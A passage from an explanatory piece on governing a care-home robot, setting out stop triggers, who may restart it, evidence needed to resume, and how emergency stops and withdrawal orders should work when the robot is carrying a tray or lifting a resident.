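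Here is how the care home might write its own rule, with invented numbers:

| Trigger | Who acts, and how fast | What the robot may still do | What restores the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | Any member of staff stops the robot at once; the supplier pauses that software version in every home within an hour | Tests in the empty ward | A known cause, a tested fix and the monitoring board's agreement; then a restart with one resident |
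| Two near misses in a stage | The manager, the same day | Carry linen in the service corridor | 299 staged repeats, in varied forms, without a failure |
| An attendant misses a planned fault | The manager, before the next shift | Work with two attendants | New tests of the attendants |
| A day's records are missing | The robot's own controller, automatically | Stay parked | Recovered records, or an explanation that the home's assessor accepts |

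Any nurse can stop the robot, but no nurse, manager or salesperson can restart it alone after an injury. This will cause some unnecessary pauses, and staff will have to carry the trays themselves at a few lunches. The home should accept that and avoid blaming anyone for a false alarm, because staff who expect a reprimand will wait to be sure before stopping the robot. It also needs to keep enough staff on the lunchtime shift to manage without the robot, or it won't be able to follow its own rule.

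Evidence for restoration should cover the type of danger as well as the particular incident. If the robot hit a walking frame because it mistook it for a chair, the supplier should also test it with canes, wheelchairs and a visitor's pushchair. The home's assessor should choose some of these tests. If the same type of incident happens again, the home should ask for more evidence than the first time, because its earlier judgement about the fix was wrong.

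### Stopping a robot that is holding something

Withdrawing a robot quickly can hurt someone if its load makes stopping unsafe. Engineers distinguish between cutting the power at once, stopping under control and then cutting the power, and stopping with the power still on. A parked robot can switch off at once. A robot carrying a full tray may need its motors to keep the tray level, and one lifting a resident may need them to hold her up.

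The supplier should therefore separate an emergency stop from an order to withdraw. An emergency stop deals with danger in the next second. A withdrawal order means that the robot may not start anything new, and has to end its current task safely:

- With empty hands, it moves out of the way and parks.
- With a tray, it sets the tray down on the nearest clear surface. If it can't find one, it stands still and calls for staff.
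- With a resident in its arms, it keeps supporting her without moving, calls for help, and lets a nurse control how it lowers her.

The last case would apply only to the hypothetical version of the robot that lifts people, and it needs hardware as well as software. Brakes should hold the arms in place if the power fails, and staff should be able to lower the resident by hand, as they can with many ordinary patient hoists. A battery that can hold the position for five minutes is inadequate if a nurse might take six to arrive at night. The gripper needs the opposite response if it traps a hand, because locking it would keep crushing the fingers. A person must be able to force it open without tools.

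Moving to a parking place is not always safe for a robot. Cruise's car had already stopped, but it then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian who was underneath it. A robot that has just touched someone should stay where it is, unless it is pressing on them, until a person has checked the scene.

Cars have the same problem when a withdrawal order arrives mid-trip. If a freeway becomes restricted while a driverless taxi is carrying a passenger on it, the taxi should take the next safe exit rather than stop in its lane, then finish the trip on surface streets or let the passenger out somewhere safe.

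The home can rehearse a withdrawal. Engineers could send the order at random moments while the robot carries water or lifts a weighted dummy, and record what it drops, how long staff take to arrive and whether they know what to do. The supplier should also block software updates while the robot is holding anything, because a robot that restarts during a lift may not detect that it is holding someone.
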